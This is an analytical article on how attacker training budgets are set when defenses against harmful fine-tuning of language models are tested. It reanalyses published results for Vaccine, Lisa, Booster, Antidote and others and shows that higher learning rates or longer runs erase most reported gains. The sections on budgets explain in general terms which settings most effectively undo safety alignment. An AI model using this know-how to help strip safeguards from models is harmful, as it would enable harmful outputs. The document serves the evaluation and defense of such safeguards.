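# Attacker Training Budgets in Tests of Defenses Against Harmful Fine-Tuning

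## How harmful fine-tuning attacks are run and scored

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a safety-aligned language model on data that includes harmful prompts paired with harmful answers. Developers ordinarily fine-tune a finished model on a small set of examples to make it better at a particular job. Safety alignment is an earlier round of similar training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Both rounds change the same weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), so fine-tuning can undo safety alignment.

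Harmful fine-tuning attacks can work with very little data. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), lists several research groups that reported such attacks within weeks of one another in late 2023, and one of those groups needed only 100 harmful examples. Companies such as OpenAI sell fine-tuning as a service, training their own models on examples that customers upload, so the finding mattered commercially from the start. Researchers have since proposed many defenses, and the survey's summary table lists nearly forty.

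The developers of a defense test it by simulating an attack. They fine-tune the protected model on harmful data and measure how harmful it becomes. They also choose the attacker budget, which covers the learning rate, the number of training steps, the number of examples, the portion of the weights that can change, and the number of configurations tried. A defense that works against an attack with a small budget may fail against one with a larger budget.

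### The two-stage test

The standard experiment simulates the use of a commercial fine-tuning service. In the first stage, the experimenters align a model. For example, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, take a pretrained model with no safety training, such as Meta's Llama2-7B, and train it on harmful questions paired with safe answers. In the second stage, the experimenters fine-tune the aligned model on a dataset that represents a customer's upload. A share p of its n examples is harmful, and the rest come from a harmless task, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. They then ask the fine-tuned model harmful questions and count the harmful answers.

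The experimenters do all this at least twice, once with the defended model and once with an undefended model that they align in the ordinary way. They use the same attack recipe on both. The gain from the defense is the difference between the two results.

Some groups skip the first stage and begin with a model that its developer has already aligned, such as Llama2-7B-chat. This is simpler, but nobody outside Meta knows exactly how the chat model was aligned, and Huang and colleagues point out in the survey that a defense might then appear to work because of some unknown step in that process. They also insist that the harmful examples in the attack differ from those used to build the defense and those in the final test. The experiments on the defense Booster (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) use different harmful examples for defense and attack, but draw both from the same distribution, so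 the defender has a fairly good idea of what the attack data will look like.

To show why the attack works, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned Llama2-7B in the same paper on purely harmful data and, separately, on film reviews alone. Harmful data made the model's answers more harmful with more training steps, while the reviews hardly affected them. The model also became better at predicting harmful answers that were not in its training data. A small harmful dataset can therefore weaken refusals in general, including refusals of questions it does not contain.

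### Who runs the training

An attack can happen on a hosted service or on released weights. On a hosted service, the provider keeps the model and runs the training. Huang and colleagues assume in the survey that the user controls only the uploaded data, while the provider picks the learning rate and the number of steps, and may also filter the data or change the training algorithm. The survey treats accidental contamination, where a user fails to notice harmful text in the data, as more common than a deliberate attack.

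With released weights, anyone can download the model and train it on their own machines. The attacker chooses every item in the budget, and any protection must already be in the weights. Huang and colleagues are pessimistic about defense here because an attacker can train for longer or substitute the weights of another, unsafe model. They also ask why anyone would attack their own copy, and mainly discuss the motive of shifting blame onto the publisher. A plainer motive is to get a capable model that answers harmful questions, and an attacker with that aim has good reason to use more than a token budget.

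### Steps, epochs and the optimizer

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the target answers. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The basic update, as Huang and colleagues write it in the Booster paper, is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(w(t))

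where w(t) stands for the weights after t updates, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate. The learning rate sets how far the weights move each time.

One update is called a step. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so the trainer uses the average gradient of a handful of examples, called a batch. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The learning rate can change during training according to a schedule, typically a short rise from near zero followed by a slow decline. If one attack keeps its learning rate constant and another lowers it from the same value to zero in a straight line, the second has half the average learning rate, even though both may report the same number.

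Most experiments replace the basic update with Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares. Adam moves each weight by the learning rate η times the average gradient, divided by the square root of the average square. This division cancels the overall size of the gradient, so a weight whose gradient keeps pointing the same way moves by about η at each step, however small that gradient is. The Booster experiments use AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

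Under Adam, any one weight can move at most roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, so an attacker can partly make up for a low learning rate by training for more steps. An attack that combines a low learning rate with few steps is weak because it can't move any weight far.

Three formulas cover the bookkeeping:

- steps = n × epochs / batch size
- distinct harmful examples = p × n
- harmful exposures = p × n × epochs

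An exposure is one use of a harmful example in training. A hypothetical attack with n = 400 examples, a harmful share of p = 0.25, 5 epochs and a batch size of 20 runs for 400 × 5 / 20 = 100 steps. Its 100 distinct harmful examples are each used five times, which gives 500 exposures, or an average of five per step.

An attacker can double the training by going from 5 epochs to 10 or from 400 examples to 800. Either change gives 200 steps and 1,000 exposures, but adding examples also raises the number of distinct examples from 100 to 200, and a more varied set may well carry over better to new questions. Doubling the batch size to 40 halves the original attack's steps to 50 but leaves the exposures at 500. "Twice the training" is therefore ambiguous unless an experimenter gives n, p, the number of epochs and the batch size. If an experiment raises n while keeping p and the epochs fixed, steps,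 distinct examples and exposures all rise together, so its results alone cannot show which of them caused the harm.

### LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning

Full-parameter fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. For a model with billions of them this takes a lot of memory, since Adam alone stores two extra numbers per weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheap alternative. It freezes the weight matrix W of a layer and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose scaled product it adds to W, so that the layer now uses

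W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the trainer picks, and α is a constant that scales the change. B normally starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins.

With d = k = 1,000 and r = 10, the matrix W has a million entries, while A and B together have 20,000, or 2% as many. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change W in any way, but LoRA can change it only by the product BA, which has rank at most 10 and so confines the change to at most ten independent directions. LoRA runs also often leave parts of the model unchanged. In the Vaccine experiments, Huang and colleagues attach the adapters to the attention modules, which relate the words of a text to one another, and keep the pretrained weights fixed.

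LoRA multiplies the changes made by A and B by α/r, so the learning rate of a LoRA attack means little unless α and r are also reported. A learning rate also does not carry over from LoRA to full-parameter training, because LoRA applies it to A and B rather than to the model's original weights. The experiments on Vaccine, Lisa and Booster all use LoRA, and in the survey Huang and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that LoRA is fast and light enough for a large commercial service. That argument fits the hosted setting but does not apply to released weights, where the attacker chooses the training method.

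### Harmful score, fine-tune accuracy and saturation

The harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful test prompts that a separate language model, called a moderation model, flags as unsafe. Lower scores are better. For Booster, Huang and colleagues use 1,000 prompts from the test portion of BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers. They score the answers with the moderation model that the creators of BeaverTails published with it.

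The score is approximate. With 1,000 prompts, a score near 30% has a sampling margin of about three percentage points either way. The moderation model also makes mistakes. When Huang and colleagues checked it for the survey, it passed 7.71% of harmful items as harmless and flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. Those rates probably vary with the kind of text, since an undefended model fine-tuned on no harmful data scored only 1.3% in the Booster tests, below that 3.64%. Even so, a gap of a point or two between defenses is weak evidence that one is better. Other groups ask GPT-4 to grade harmfulness on a five-point scale, or search the answers for set phrases, so their figures can't be compared directly with these percentages.

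Fine-tune accuracy is accuracy on the benign task that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Experimenters measure it because a provider could keep the harmful score low just by refusing to train the model. A useful defense has to keep that score low while still letting the model learn the customer's task. However, fine-tune accuracy can't be used to detect an attack. When Huang and colleagues raised the harmful share of the fine-tuning data from 5% to 20% in the Booster tests, the undefended model's harmful score rose from 21.9% to 61.7%, while its accuracy on film reviews stayed between 91.7% and 93.1%.

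An attack is saturated when more training no longer makes the undefended model more harmful. Another series from Huang and colleagues illustrates this, though they do not use the term. They kept the harmful share at one tenth and increased the total number of examples:

| Examples (n) | Harmful score of the undefended model |
|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6% |
| 1,000 | 33.7% |
| 1,500 | 63.9% |
| 2,000 | 74.0% |
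| 2,500 | 75.3% |

The undefended model's score rises by sixty points between 500 and 2,000 examples and then by 1.3 points, which is within the noise. At 1,000 examples, it is less than halfway to this plateau. A comparison at that point can show that a defended model becomes harmful more slowly, but not whether it would level off at a lower score or reach the same one with more training. To find out, the experimenters have to continue training past the plateau. The plateau is also specific to one training recipe, since a model whose score stops rising with more examples at a low learning rate may still become more harmful at a higher one.

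### Five defenses

Most of the evidence on attacker budgets concerns five defenses. Four are alignment-stage defenses, which the developer applies before the attack and which do not control how the model is trained afterward.

Vaccine works on the hidden embeddings, the numbers that a model's layers pass to one another, because Huang and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning shifts them. During alignment, it adds the small disturbance to these embeddings that most increases the loss on safe answers, and trains the weights to keep that loss low despite the disturbance.

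RepNoise (representation noising) also uses harmful examples during alignment. It raises the model's loss on them and pushes their embeddings towards random noise, which is meant to leave less harmful knowledge for an attacker to recover.

TAR (tampering attack resistance) simulates harmful fine-tuning during alignment and trains the model so that its loss on harmful examples stays high after that fine-tuning. An extra loss term on harmless questions protects the model's general ability.

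Booster also simulates an attack, but only one step of it. Here h(w) is the loss on harmful examples at weights w, and w′ is the weights after the simulated step. TAR trains the model to make h(w′) large, whereas Booster trains it to make the drop h(w) − h(w′) small, so that harmful training progresses more slowly.

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a fine-tuning-stage defense, meaning that it changes the fine-tuning process itself. It alternates between training on the user's data and training on alignment data, with a penalty that grows with the squared distance the weights have moved since the last switch.

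Lisa can therefore protect a hosted service, where the provider runs every step, but not released weights, since an attacker would leave it out. The other four can in principle work in both settings, but they must prepare the model for an attack of unknown size. Huang and colleagues proposed Lisa partly because they had observed that Vaccine's protection can still fail when the user's task needs more fine-tuning steps.

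## Default attack settings in the Vaccine, Lisa and Booster papers

One group at the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote the Vaccine, Lisa and Booster papers, and their attacks share most settings. The table shows each paper's default attack with film reviews from the public dataset SST2 as the harmless task. The last three rows follow from the formulas in the previous section.

| Setting | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
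|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B |
| Examples (n) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful share (p) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Batch size | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Epochs | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| LoRA rank (r) | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| LoRA α | not stated | not stated | 4 |
| Steps | 4,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Distinct harmful examples | 100 | 500 | 100 |
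| Harmful exposures | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Vaccine gives p = 0.1 as the default share of harmful data, but two of its "default" results tables repeat the scores that a third table lists under p = 0.05. At p = 0.05, the attack has only 50 distinct harmful examples and 1,000 exposures.

### How the settings passed from paper to paper

The learning rate comes from the Vaccine paper. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues explain that they chose a lower rate because a higher one made the harmful effect of fine-tuning stronger without improving fine-tune accuracy. This is a poor way to choose a test attack, because the experimenters knew of a stronger attack and ran the weaker one, though it is sensible for a provider, whose customers would gain nothing from the higher rate. They don't report how much stronger the attack was at the higher rate. The Vaccine and Lisa papers both vary the harmful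 share, the number of examples, the base model and the task, but neither includes a sweep over the attacker's learning rate or number of epochs.

For Lisa, Huang and colleagues kept Vaccine's two-stage design, with one LoRA adapter for alignment and another for the attack. They also kept the learning rate, batch size, rank and number of epochs, but raised n from 1,000 to 5,000, which made the attack five times as long. For Booster, they cite Vaccine as the source of the learning rate, but they returned to 1,000 examples and doubled the batch size, so the attack has half as many steps as Vaccine's and a tenth as many as Lisa's. They also changed the adapter, which has α = 4 and r = 32, so LoRA multiplies the learned change by one eighth. In their survey of the field, the group argues for the same two-stage design and for LoRA, so later developers who copy this setup can cite a recommendation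 as well as a precedent.

The training budget for the attack using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shrank much more. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples for 50 epochs, or 50,000 steps, because the model took longer to learn this task. The Lisa experiments used the same settings. The Booster experiments used 1,000 examples and 20 epochs, or 2,000 steps. The undefended Llama2-7B solved 16.1% of the test problems after this shorter run, compared with 23.4% in the Vaccine paper and 22.1% in the Lisa paper. In the Booster tests, its accuracy rose from 12.4% with 500 examples to 19.3% with 2,000. An honest customer who wanted a model good at mathematics would therefore want a longer run than Booster's default.

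The attacks are also small compared with the alignment training that precedes them. Booster's alignment stage has 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005. With Adam, the product of these two numbers is a rough cap on how far any one weight can move, which is 5 for this stage. The attack's cap is 2,000 × 0.00001 = 0.02, or 250 times smaller. The same ratio is 500 for Vaccine and 300 for Lisa. These ratios are rough because weights usually move much less than the cap, and in the Vaccine experiments the learning rate falls during both stages. An attacker also doesn't have to reverse all of the alignment training to get harmful answers. Still, the ratios roughly indicate how far someone could raise the attack budget before it became large by the developers' own standards.

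### Booster's default attack and its results

Booster's default attack mixes 900 film reviews with 100 harmful question-answer pairs. With a batch size of 10, an epoch takes 100 steps, so 20 epochs take 2,000. An average batch contains one harmful example, and the model sees each harmful example 20 times. Huang and colleagues report these results:

| Defense | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
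|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 93.1% |
| RepNoise | 32.1% | 93.0% |
| Vaccine | 28.3% | 93.7% |
| Lisa | 23.7% | 92.3% |
| Booster | 8.3% | 93.2% |

Booster's lead of 25.4 points over the undefended model is far too large to be noise, and it comes with no loss of accuracy. RepNoise leads by only 1.6 points, which could easily be noise. One of the paper's own checks sets the size of the attack step that Booster simulates during alignment to zero, which turns Booster into ordinary alignment. Its score should then match that of the undefended model, but it was 31.8%, or 1.9 points lower, which gives a sense of how much scores vary between runs.

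Lisa's result may understate how well Lisa can work. Huang and colleagues set its distance penalty to 0.01 for this comparison, after trying four values, but the default in the Lisa paper is 1. In that paper's tests, the harmful score was 40.9% with a penalty of 1, 50.0% with a penalty of 0.01 and 49.0% with no penalty, so a penalty of 0.01 did not lower the score. The two sets of experiments differ in other ways, so the same penalty may not have the same effect in both.

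Booster is also sensitive to its own settings. When Huang and colleagues raised the size of the simulated step from 0.1 to 0.5, the harmful score after the attack rose from 8.3% to 72.4%, much worse than with no defense. Developers can only find good values by running attacks, and Huang and colleagues varied the defenses' settings but kept the attack's learning rate and number of epochs fixed. Values that work against a 2,000-step attack may not work against a longer one.

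The same recipe also damages some models much more than others. Without a defense, Google's Gemma2-9B reached a harmful score of 64.3% on film reviews, while Alibaba's Qwen2-7B reached 25.5%. Booster reduced these scores to 11.2% and 1.6%. A budget that nearly strips the safety training from one model may barely affect another, so experimenters have to check for saturation on each model they test.

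### The attack stops before the undefended model levels off

The next table adds the four defenses to the series in which Huang and colleagues raised the number of examples. The harmful share stays at 0.1 and the number of epochs at 20.

| Examples (n) | Steps | None | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster | Booster's lead over no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6% | 13.3% | 4.5% | 10.6% | 3.8% | 9.8 |
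| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7% | 32.1% | 28.3% | 23.7% | 8.3% | 25.4 |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9% | 58.2% | 53.6% | 33.5% | 20.1% | 43.8 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0% | 68.6% | 66.7% | 46.7% | 33.6% | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3% | 73.1% | 73.8% | 51.5% | 50.9% | 24.4 |

The default attack, in the second row, is not saturated. Huang and colleagues plotted the harmful score during training and remark that the undefended model's score still seemed to be rising after 2,000 steps. In the Vaccine paper, they found that the undefended model's loss on safe answers began to climb only after about 1,500 steps, and they suggest that the model may start to forget its alignment at that point. The two setups differ in batch size and adapter rank, so the 1,500-step figure may not apply exactly to Booster. If it does, Booster's default attack ends soon after the model starts to forget its alignment.

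At the default budget, Booster's lead could mean that it prevents harm or only delays it, but the two would look different over a longer attack. Suppose the undefended model's harmful score after n examples is H(n). A defense that only slows the attack down by a factor k produces the curve H(n/k), so its lead is

H(n) − H(n/k)

This lead starts near zero, grows while the undefended model gets worse, and shrinks back to zero as the defended model becomes just as bad. If a defense prevents harm, the defended model's curve levels off at a lower score, and the lead remains however long the attack runs.

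As the number of training examples grows, Booster's lead over the undefended model rises from 9.8 to 43.8 points and then falls to 24.4, as expected if Booster delays the attack. Booster takes about twice as many examples to reach the same score. With 2,000 examples it scores 33.6%, almost exactly what the undefended model scores with 1,000. With 2,500 it scores 50.9%, close to the 48.8% estimated for the undefended model with 1,250 by linear interpolation between its scores at 1,000 and 1,500. Booster does somewhat better than a twofold delay at the default budget, where it scores 8.3% and the undefended model scores 13.6% with half the data.

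Booster's score also shows no sign of leveling off. It rises by 13.5 points between 1,500 and 2,000 examples and by 17.3 points between 2,000 and 2,500. If the factor of two held, Booster would reach 74% at about 4,000 examples. This extrapolates beyond the 2,500 examples at which Huang and colleagues stopped, but another of their experiments supports it. They repeated the series with models aligned on 500 safe answers, a tenth of the usual number. Booster reached 67.3% with 2,000 attack examples and 71.8% with 2,500, close to the undefended model's 75.3% in the main series.

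A delay is also expected, since Booster's training aims to slow harmful fine-tuning. In the plots from Huang and colleagues, the loss on harmful answers falls more slowly with Booster than without it, but it falls in both cases. The delay can still be useful to a provider that controls the number of steps.

Lisa's curve looks different. Its score rises by only 4.8 points over the last 500 examples and ends 23.8 points below the undefended model's, so it may be approaching a lower plateau. The contrast is sharper when the harmless task is mathematics:

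| Examples (n) | None | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.6% | 1.2% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 10.5% | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,500 | 41.6% | 23.6% | 9.1% | 18.1% |
| 2,000 | 58.6% | 36.9% | 9.8% | 38.5% |

At the default of 1,000 examples, the harmful scores of the three defenses shown are within a point of one another. Booster looks like the best choice because the model also solves 18.1% of the test problems, compared with 11.8% under Lisa. At 2,000 examples, Booster's harmful score is almost four times Lisa's and slightly above Vaccine's. Booster is still more accurate than Lisa, at 21.3% to 16.1%, so a developer has to decide how much safety to give up for the extra accuracy, a tradeoff that results at the default budget don't show.

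Huang and colleagues also combined the two defenses, and the result stayed between 1.4% and 2.1% across the whole range. This is the best evidence of prevention in the Booster paper, though the undefended model was still getting worse when the series ended. The combination depends on Lisa, so it only helps if the defender runs the fine-tuning.

The longest attack in the paper uses AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with answers written by GPT-4. It runs for 100 epochs on 700 examples, or 7,000 steps, so the model trains on each of the 70 harmful examples 100 times. The undefended model scored 40.7% and Booster 36.7%, a lead of only 4 points. Vaccine scored 43.4%, slightly worse than no defense, and Lisa scored 14.3%. Booster's small lead fits the idea of a delay. However, AlpacaEval teaches the model to write long, helpful answers, while the film reviews teach it to reply with one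 word, and this could also affect how readily it answers harmful questions.

### More steps or more harmful examples

In the film-review series above, steps and harmful examples both grow with n. Huang and colleagues also ran a series that fixed n at 1,000 and varied the harmful share, which helps to separate the two. Some attacks in the two series use the same number of distinct harmful examples and the same number of exposures but a different number of steps:

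| Distinct harmful examples | Exposures | n and p | Steps | None | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 500 at 0.1 | 1,000 | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 at 0.05 | 2,000 | 21.9% | 4.8% |
| 150 | 3,000 | 1,000 at 0.15 | 2,000 | 49.3% | 14.2% |
| 150 | 3,000 | 1,500 at 0.1 | 3,000 | 63.9% | 20.1% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 1,000 at 0.2 | 2,000 | 61.7% | 25.5% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 2,000 at 0.1 | 4,000 | 74.0% | 33.6% |

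In each pair, the attack with more steps damages the undefended model more, by 8 to 15 points, even though the only additional data is harmless film reviews. An attacker can therefore make the attack stronger without finding new harmful data. A likely reason for the extra damage is that, under Adam, spreading the same harmful examples over more batches lets them move the weights in more updates.

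The amount of harmful data matters more than the number of steps. Starting from the default attack, doubling the harmful share to 0.2 keeps the number of steps at 2,000 and raises the undefended model's score from 33.7% to 61.7%. Doubling the steps as well, by adding 1,000 film reviews, raises it by another 12.3 points. These results don't show whether the model needed more varied harmful examples or just more exposures to harmful text, because both the number of distinct examples and the number of exposures doubled. Separating these explanations would require training on the same 100 harmful examples for more epochs.

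### Vaccine's gain under a longer attack

Scores from the three papers are not comparable, even when the attacks look alike. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, 10% of them harmful, the undefended Llama2-7B scores 55.2% in the Vaccine paper, 44.7% in the Lisa paper and 33.7% in the Booster paper. Much of the difference probably comes from the alignment stage. The Vaccine paper aligned the model with 2,000 safe answers, and after fine-tuning on film reviews alone, the model gave harmful answers to 48.6% of the test prompts. The Booster paper used 5,000 safe answers from an enriched version of the data, and the corresponding figure is 1.3%.

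This high starting point affects how to interpret Vaccine's original result. At a harmful share of 0.1, Vaccine scored 48.2%, 7 points lower than the undefended model. With no harmful data, it scored 42.4%, already 6.2 points lower. The attack raised the undefended model's score by 6.6 points and Vaccine's by 5.8, so most of the reported improvement came from the model being safer even without harmful data, and little came from resistance to the attack. At a share of 0.2, the improvement fell to 3.4 points.

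The Lisa paper tests Vaccine against longer attacks. Huang and colleagues kept the harmful share at 0.1 and raised n from 1,000 to 5,000:

| Examples (n) | Steps | None | Vaccine | Vaccine's gain | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 44.7% | 34.6% | 10.1 | 34.8% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 51.0% | 47.1% | 3.9 | 34.9% |
| 3,000 | 12,000 | 51.4% | 48.5% | 2.9 | 35.4% |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 52.0% | 51.3% | 0.7 | 37.1% |
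| 5,000 | 20,000 | 51.6% | 52.7% | −1.1 | 40.2% |

The undefended model hardly changes after 2,000 examples, so the attack is close to saturated at this learning rate. It also scores within a few points of a model that never had any safety training, which stays between 53% and 56%. Vaccine starts 10 points better than the undefended model, and at 1,000 examples, the default in both the Vaccine and Booster papers, it looks as good as Lisa. By 5,000 examples, Vaccine is no better than the undefended model.

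Lisa's score is still 11.4 points below the undefended model's at 5,000 examples, but it rises by 3.1 points in the last row after barely moving in the first three. So before Huang and colleagues returned to 1,000 examples for Booster, they already had an attack that saturated the undefended model, and they had seen a gain measured at 1,000 examples disappear under that attack.

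## What a higher learning rate does to reported gains

The Vaccine, Lisa and Booster experiments all attack at a learning rate of 0.00001 (1e-5). Two of the same researchers later varied the rate in *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), which tested four existing defenses at rates from 0.0000001 to 0.001 (1e-7 to 1e-3) and concluded that all four fail when the rate is high enough or the fine-tuning runs for enough epochs.

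The figures below come from the 2024 preprint. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) published a version of it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The abstract of that version repeats the conclusion but leaves out the preprint's claim that such high settings are necessary for good fine-tune accuracy.

### The Antidote learning-rate sweep

Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B on 5,000 safe answers for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-3, with LoRA adapters of rank 256. Their default attack trains on 5,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, for 20 epochs. That gives 1,000 distinct harmful examples and 20,000 harmful exposures, both ten times as many as in Booster's default attack. The learning-rate sweep used GSM8K as the harmless task. Its highest rate matches the alignment rate, and the two stages use the same number of examples and epochs, so at that rate the attack trains the model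 about as hard as the alignment did.

Huang and colleagues tested Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa and LDIFS, a fine-tuning-stage defense that penalizes drift in the model's internal features away from those of the aligned model. Their own defense, Antidote, is applied after fine-tuning. The provider runs harmful examples through the fine-tuned model, scores each weight by its size times the size of its inputs, and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. Antidote removes 20% of the weights by default and 5% in the GSM8K tests. They reason that removing harmful weights should work no matter what training produced them.

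In each cell, the first number is the harmful score and the number in parentheses is the fine-tune accuracy, both in percent:

| Defense | 1e-7 | 1e-6 | 1e-5 | 1e-4 | 1e-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 (4.3) | 70.3 (14.0) | 80.1 (23.1) | 77.8 (21.9) | 79.8 (23.3) |
| RepNoise | 52.5 (4.8) | 70.1 (12.6) | 79.0 (24.9) | 80.2 (23.5) | 75.5 (24.7) |
| Vaccine | 46.5 (1.8) | 66.0 (10.9) | 79.4 (25.5) | 80.6 (24.2) | 77.5 (25.8) |
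| Lisa | 52.3 (4.0) | 55.0 (5.7) | 64.4 (13.6) | 73.2 (21.9) | 77.3 (24.7) |
| LDIFS | 53.2 (4.0) | 56.1 (4.8) | 59.0 (5.4) | 68.5 (6.1) | 78.5 (14.1) |
| Antidote | 53.5 (4.1) | 61.8 (11.2) | 65.6 (17.5) | 65.3 (16.1) | 68.8 (20.4) |

Vaccine's lead over the undefended model shrinks from 6.3 points at a learning rate of 1e-7 to 0.7 at 1e-5, and at 1e-4 Vaccine is 2.8 points worse. Differences of two or three points are within the noise here, so Vaccine gives no measurable protection at 1e-5 or above. Even its lead at 1e-7 probably has little to do with resisting the attack, because the gap was slightly larger when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on film reviews with no harmful data (44.8% for Vaccine and 52.3% for the undefended model). RepNoise stays close to the undefended model until the highest rate, where it scores 4.3 points lower.

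Lisa keeps its advantage up to a higher learning rate. It leads by 15.7 points at 1e-5, the rate in its original tests, but by only 2.5 at 1e-3. LDIFS's lead falls from 21.1 points to 1.3 over the same range. Huang and colleagues explain that a higher rate makes it easier to undo protection that the model acquired during alignment. Lisa and LDIFS use a penalty to keep the model close to its aligned state, but large enough steps still move it far away.

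The undefended model is already saturated at a learning rate of 1e-5, since its score doesn't rise at the two higher rates. Over the same range, Lisa's score rises by another 12.9 points and LDIFS's by 19.5. An experimenter who stops at the first rate that saturates the undefended model can therefore still overstate a defense, so the defended model needs its own saturation check.

Antidote's own score depends on the learning rate, rising from 53.5% to 68.8%. At 1e-3, Antidote still has a lead of 11 points, while the other defenses have almost none, but it loses about three points of accuracy.

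### Comparing defenses at the same accuracy

Training that is too weak to teach the model anything also looks safe. At a learning rate of 1e-7, the models solve about 4% of the math problems. LDIFS hardly improves on this at any rate below 1e-3, and it solves only 5.4% at 1e-5, where its lead looks most impressive. At 1e-6, where Lisa leads by 15.3 points, its accuracy is 5.7%, compared with 14.0% for the undefended model.

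The preprint's tests on film reviews provide an even clearer example. With 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 1e-4, Lisa had a harmful score of 52.4%, no higher than without any harmful data. Its accuracy was 33.7% on a task with two possible answers, where random guessing would get about half right. With 3,000 examples, accuracy rose to 91.2% and the harmful score to 64.3%. Huang and colleagues call Lisa's accuracy in this series unacceptably low.

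A fairer comparison is between the two models at the same accuracy, with each trained at whatever learning rate it needs to reach it. The sweep has enough data to do this roughly. The next table gives the undefended model's estimated harmful score at the defended model's accuracy, based on linear interpolation between the undefended runs at 1e-7, 1e-6 and 1e-5.

| Defended run | Accuracy | Harmful score | Undefended, same accuracy | Lead at same rate | Lead at same accuracy |
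|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, 1e-6 | 10.9% | 66.0% | 64.7% | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Lisa, 1e-5 | 13.6% | 64.4% | 69.6% | 15.7 | 5.2 |
| LDIFS, 1e-5 | 5.4% | 59.0% | 54.8% | 21.1 | −4.2 |
| LDIFS, 1e-3 | 14.1% | 78.5% | 70.4% | 1.3 | −8.1 |
| Antidote, 1e-5 | 17.5% | 65.6% | 74.1% | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Antidote, 1e-3 | 20.4% | 68.8% | 77.2% | 11.0 | 8.4 |

LDIFS goes from the best defense at 1e-5 to worse than no defense. A provider would get a safer model with the same math skill by fine-tuning an undefended model at a lower learning rate. Lisa loses about two thirds of its lead. Sampling error in the accuracy figures alone can shift these estimates by two to four points, so Lisa's remaining 5.2 points are weak evidence and Antidote's 8.5 are somewhat stronger. Comparing models at equal accuracy can also help a defense. In the Booster tests, the model with Booster solved slightly more math problems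 than the undefended one after the same attack, so it would need less training to reach the same accuracy.

Matched accuracy matters most on a hosted service, where the provider has to give customers a useful model. Someone attacking released weights may not care about math, so in that setting accuracy on a benign task is mainly a check that the run was strong enough to teach the model something.

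The sweep also bears on the claim that the ICML abstract leaves out. The undefended model's accuracy stops improving at a learning rate of 1e-5, so an honest customer with 5,000 examples doesn't need a higher one. But with Lisa, the customer needs 1e-4 to reach about the same accuracy, and at that rate Lisa leads the undefended model by only 4.6 points.

### One epoch at a higher rate

Huang and colleagues also varied the number of epochs, again on GSM8K. A caption in the preprint lists the learning rate for this test as 1e-5, but the 20-epoch results exactly match those at 1e-4 in the rate sweep, so the rate was almost certainly 1e-4.

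| Defense | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 (21.0) | 78.9 (25.8) | 79.9 (26.5) | 77.8 (21.9) | 78.7 (24.6) |
| RepNoise | 76.3 (19.7) | 79.5 (26.2) | 79.0 (26.1) | 80.2 (23.5) | 80.8 (22.7) |
| Vaccine | 75.8 (20.4) | 82.1 (26.0) | 79.6 (25.1) | 80.6 (24.2) | 80.4 (22.6) |
| Lisa | 55.4 (4.5) | 54.8 (4.5) | 71.5 (21.7) | 73.2 (21.9) | 75.0 (24.4) |
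| LDIFS | 56.7 (4.9) | 61.5 (5.0) | 64.9 (5.7) | 68.5 (6.1) | 72.4 (6.1) |
| Antidote | 61.5 (13.6) | 66.8 (17.8) | 66.6 (19.8) | 65.3 (16.1) | 63.6 (13.9) |

One epoch brings Vaccine to 75.8%, level with the undefended model, so a short attack is not necessarily a weak one. Measured by the learning rate times the number of steps, one epoch at 1e-4 is worth 20 epochs at 5e-6. The rate sweep has no run at 5e-6, but its results at 1e-6 and 1e-5 give an estimate for one, by interpolating on a logarithmic scale:

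| Defense | Estimate for 20 epochs at 5e-6 | Measured for 1 epoch at 1e-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 76.5% |
| RepNoise | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Vaccine | 75.4% | 75.8% |

The agreement is surprisingly good for such a crude rule, and the accuracies also agree to within two points. For these models, an attacker can apparently train for one-twentieth as long by raising the learning rate 20-fold, so a limit on epochs does little good unless the provider also limits the learning rate.

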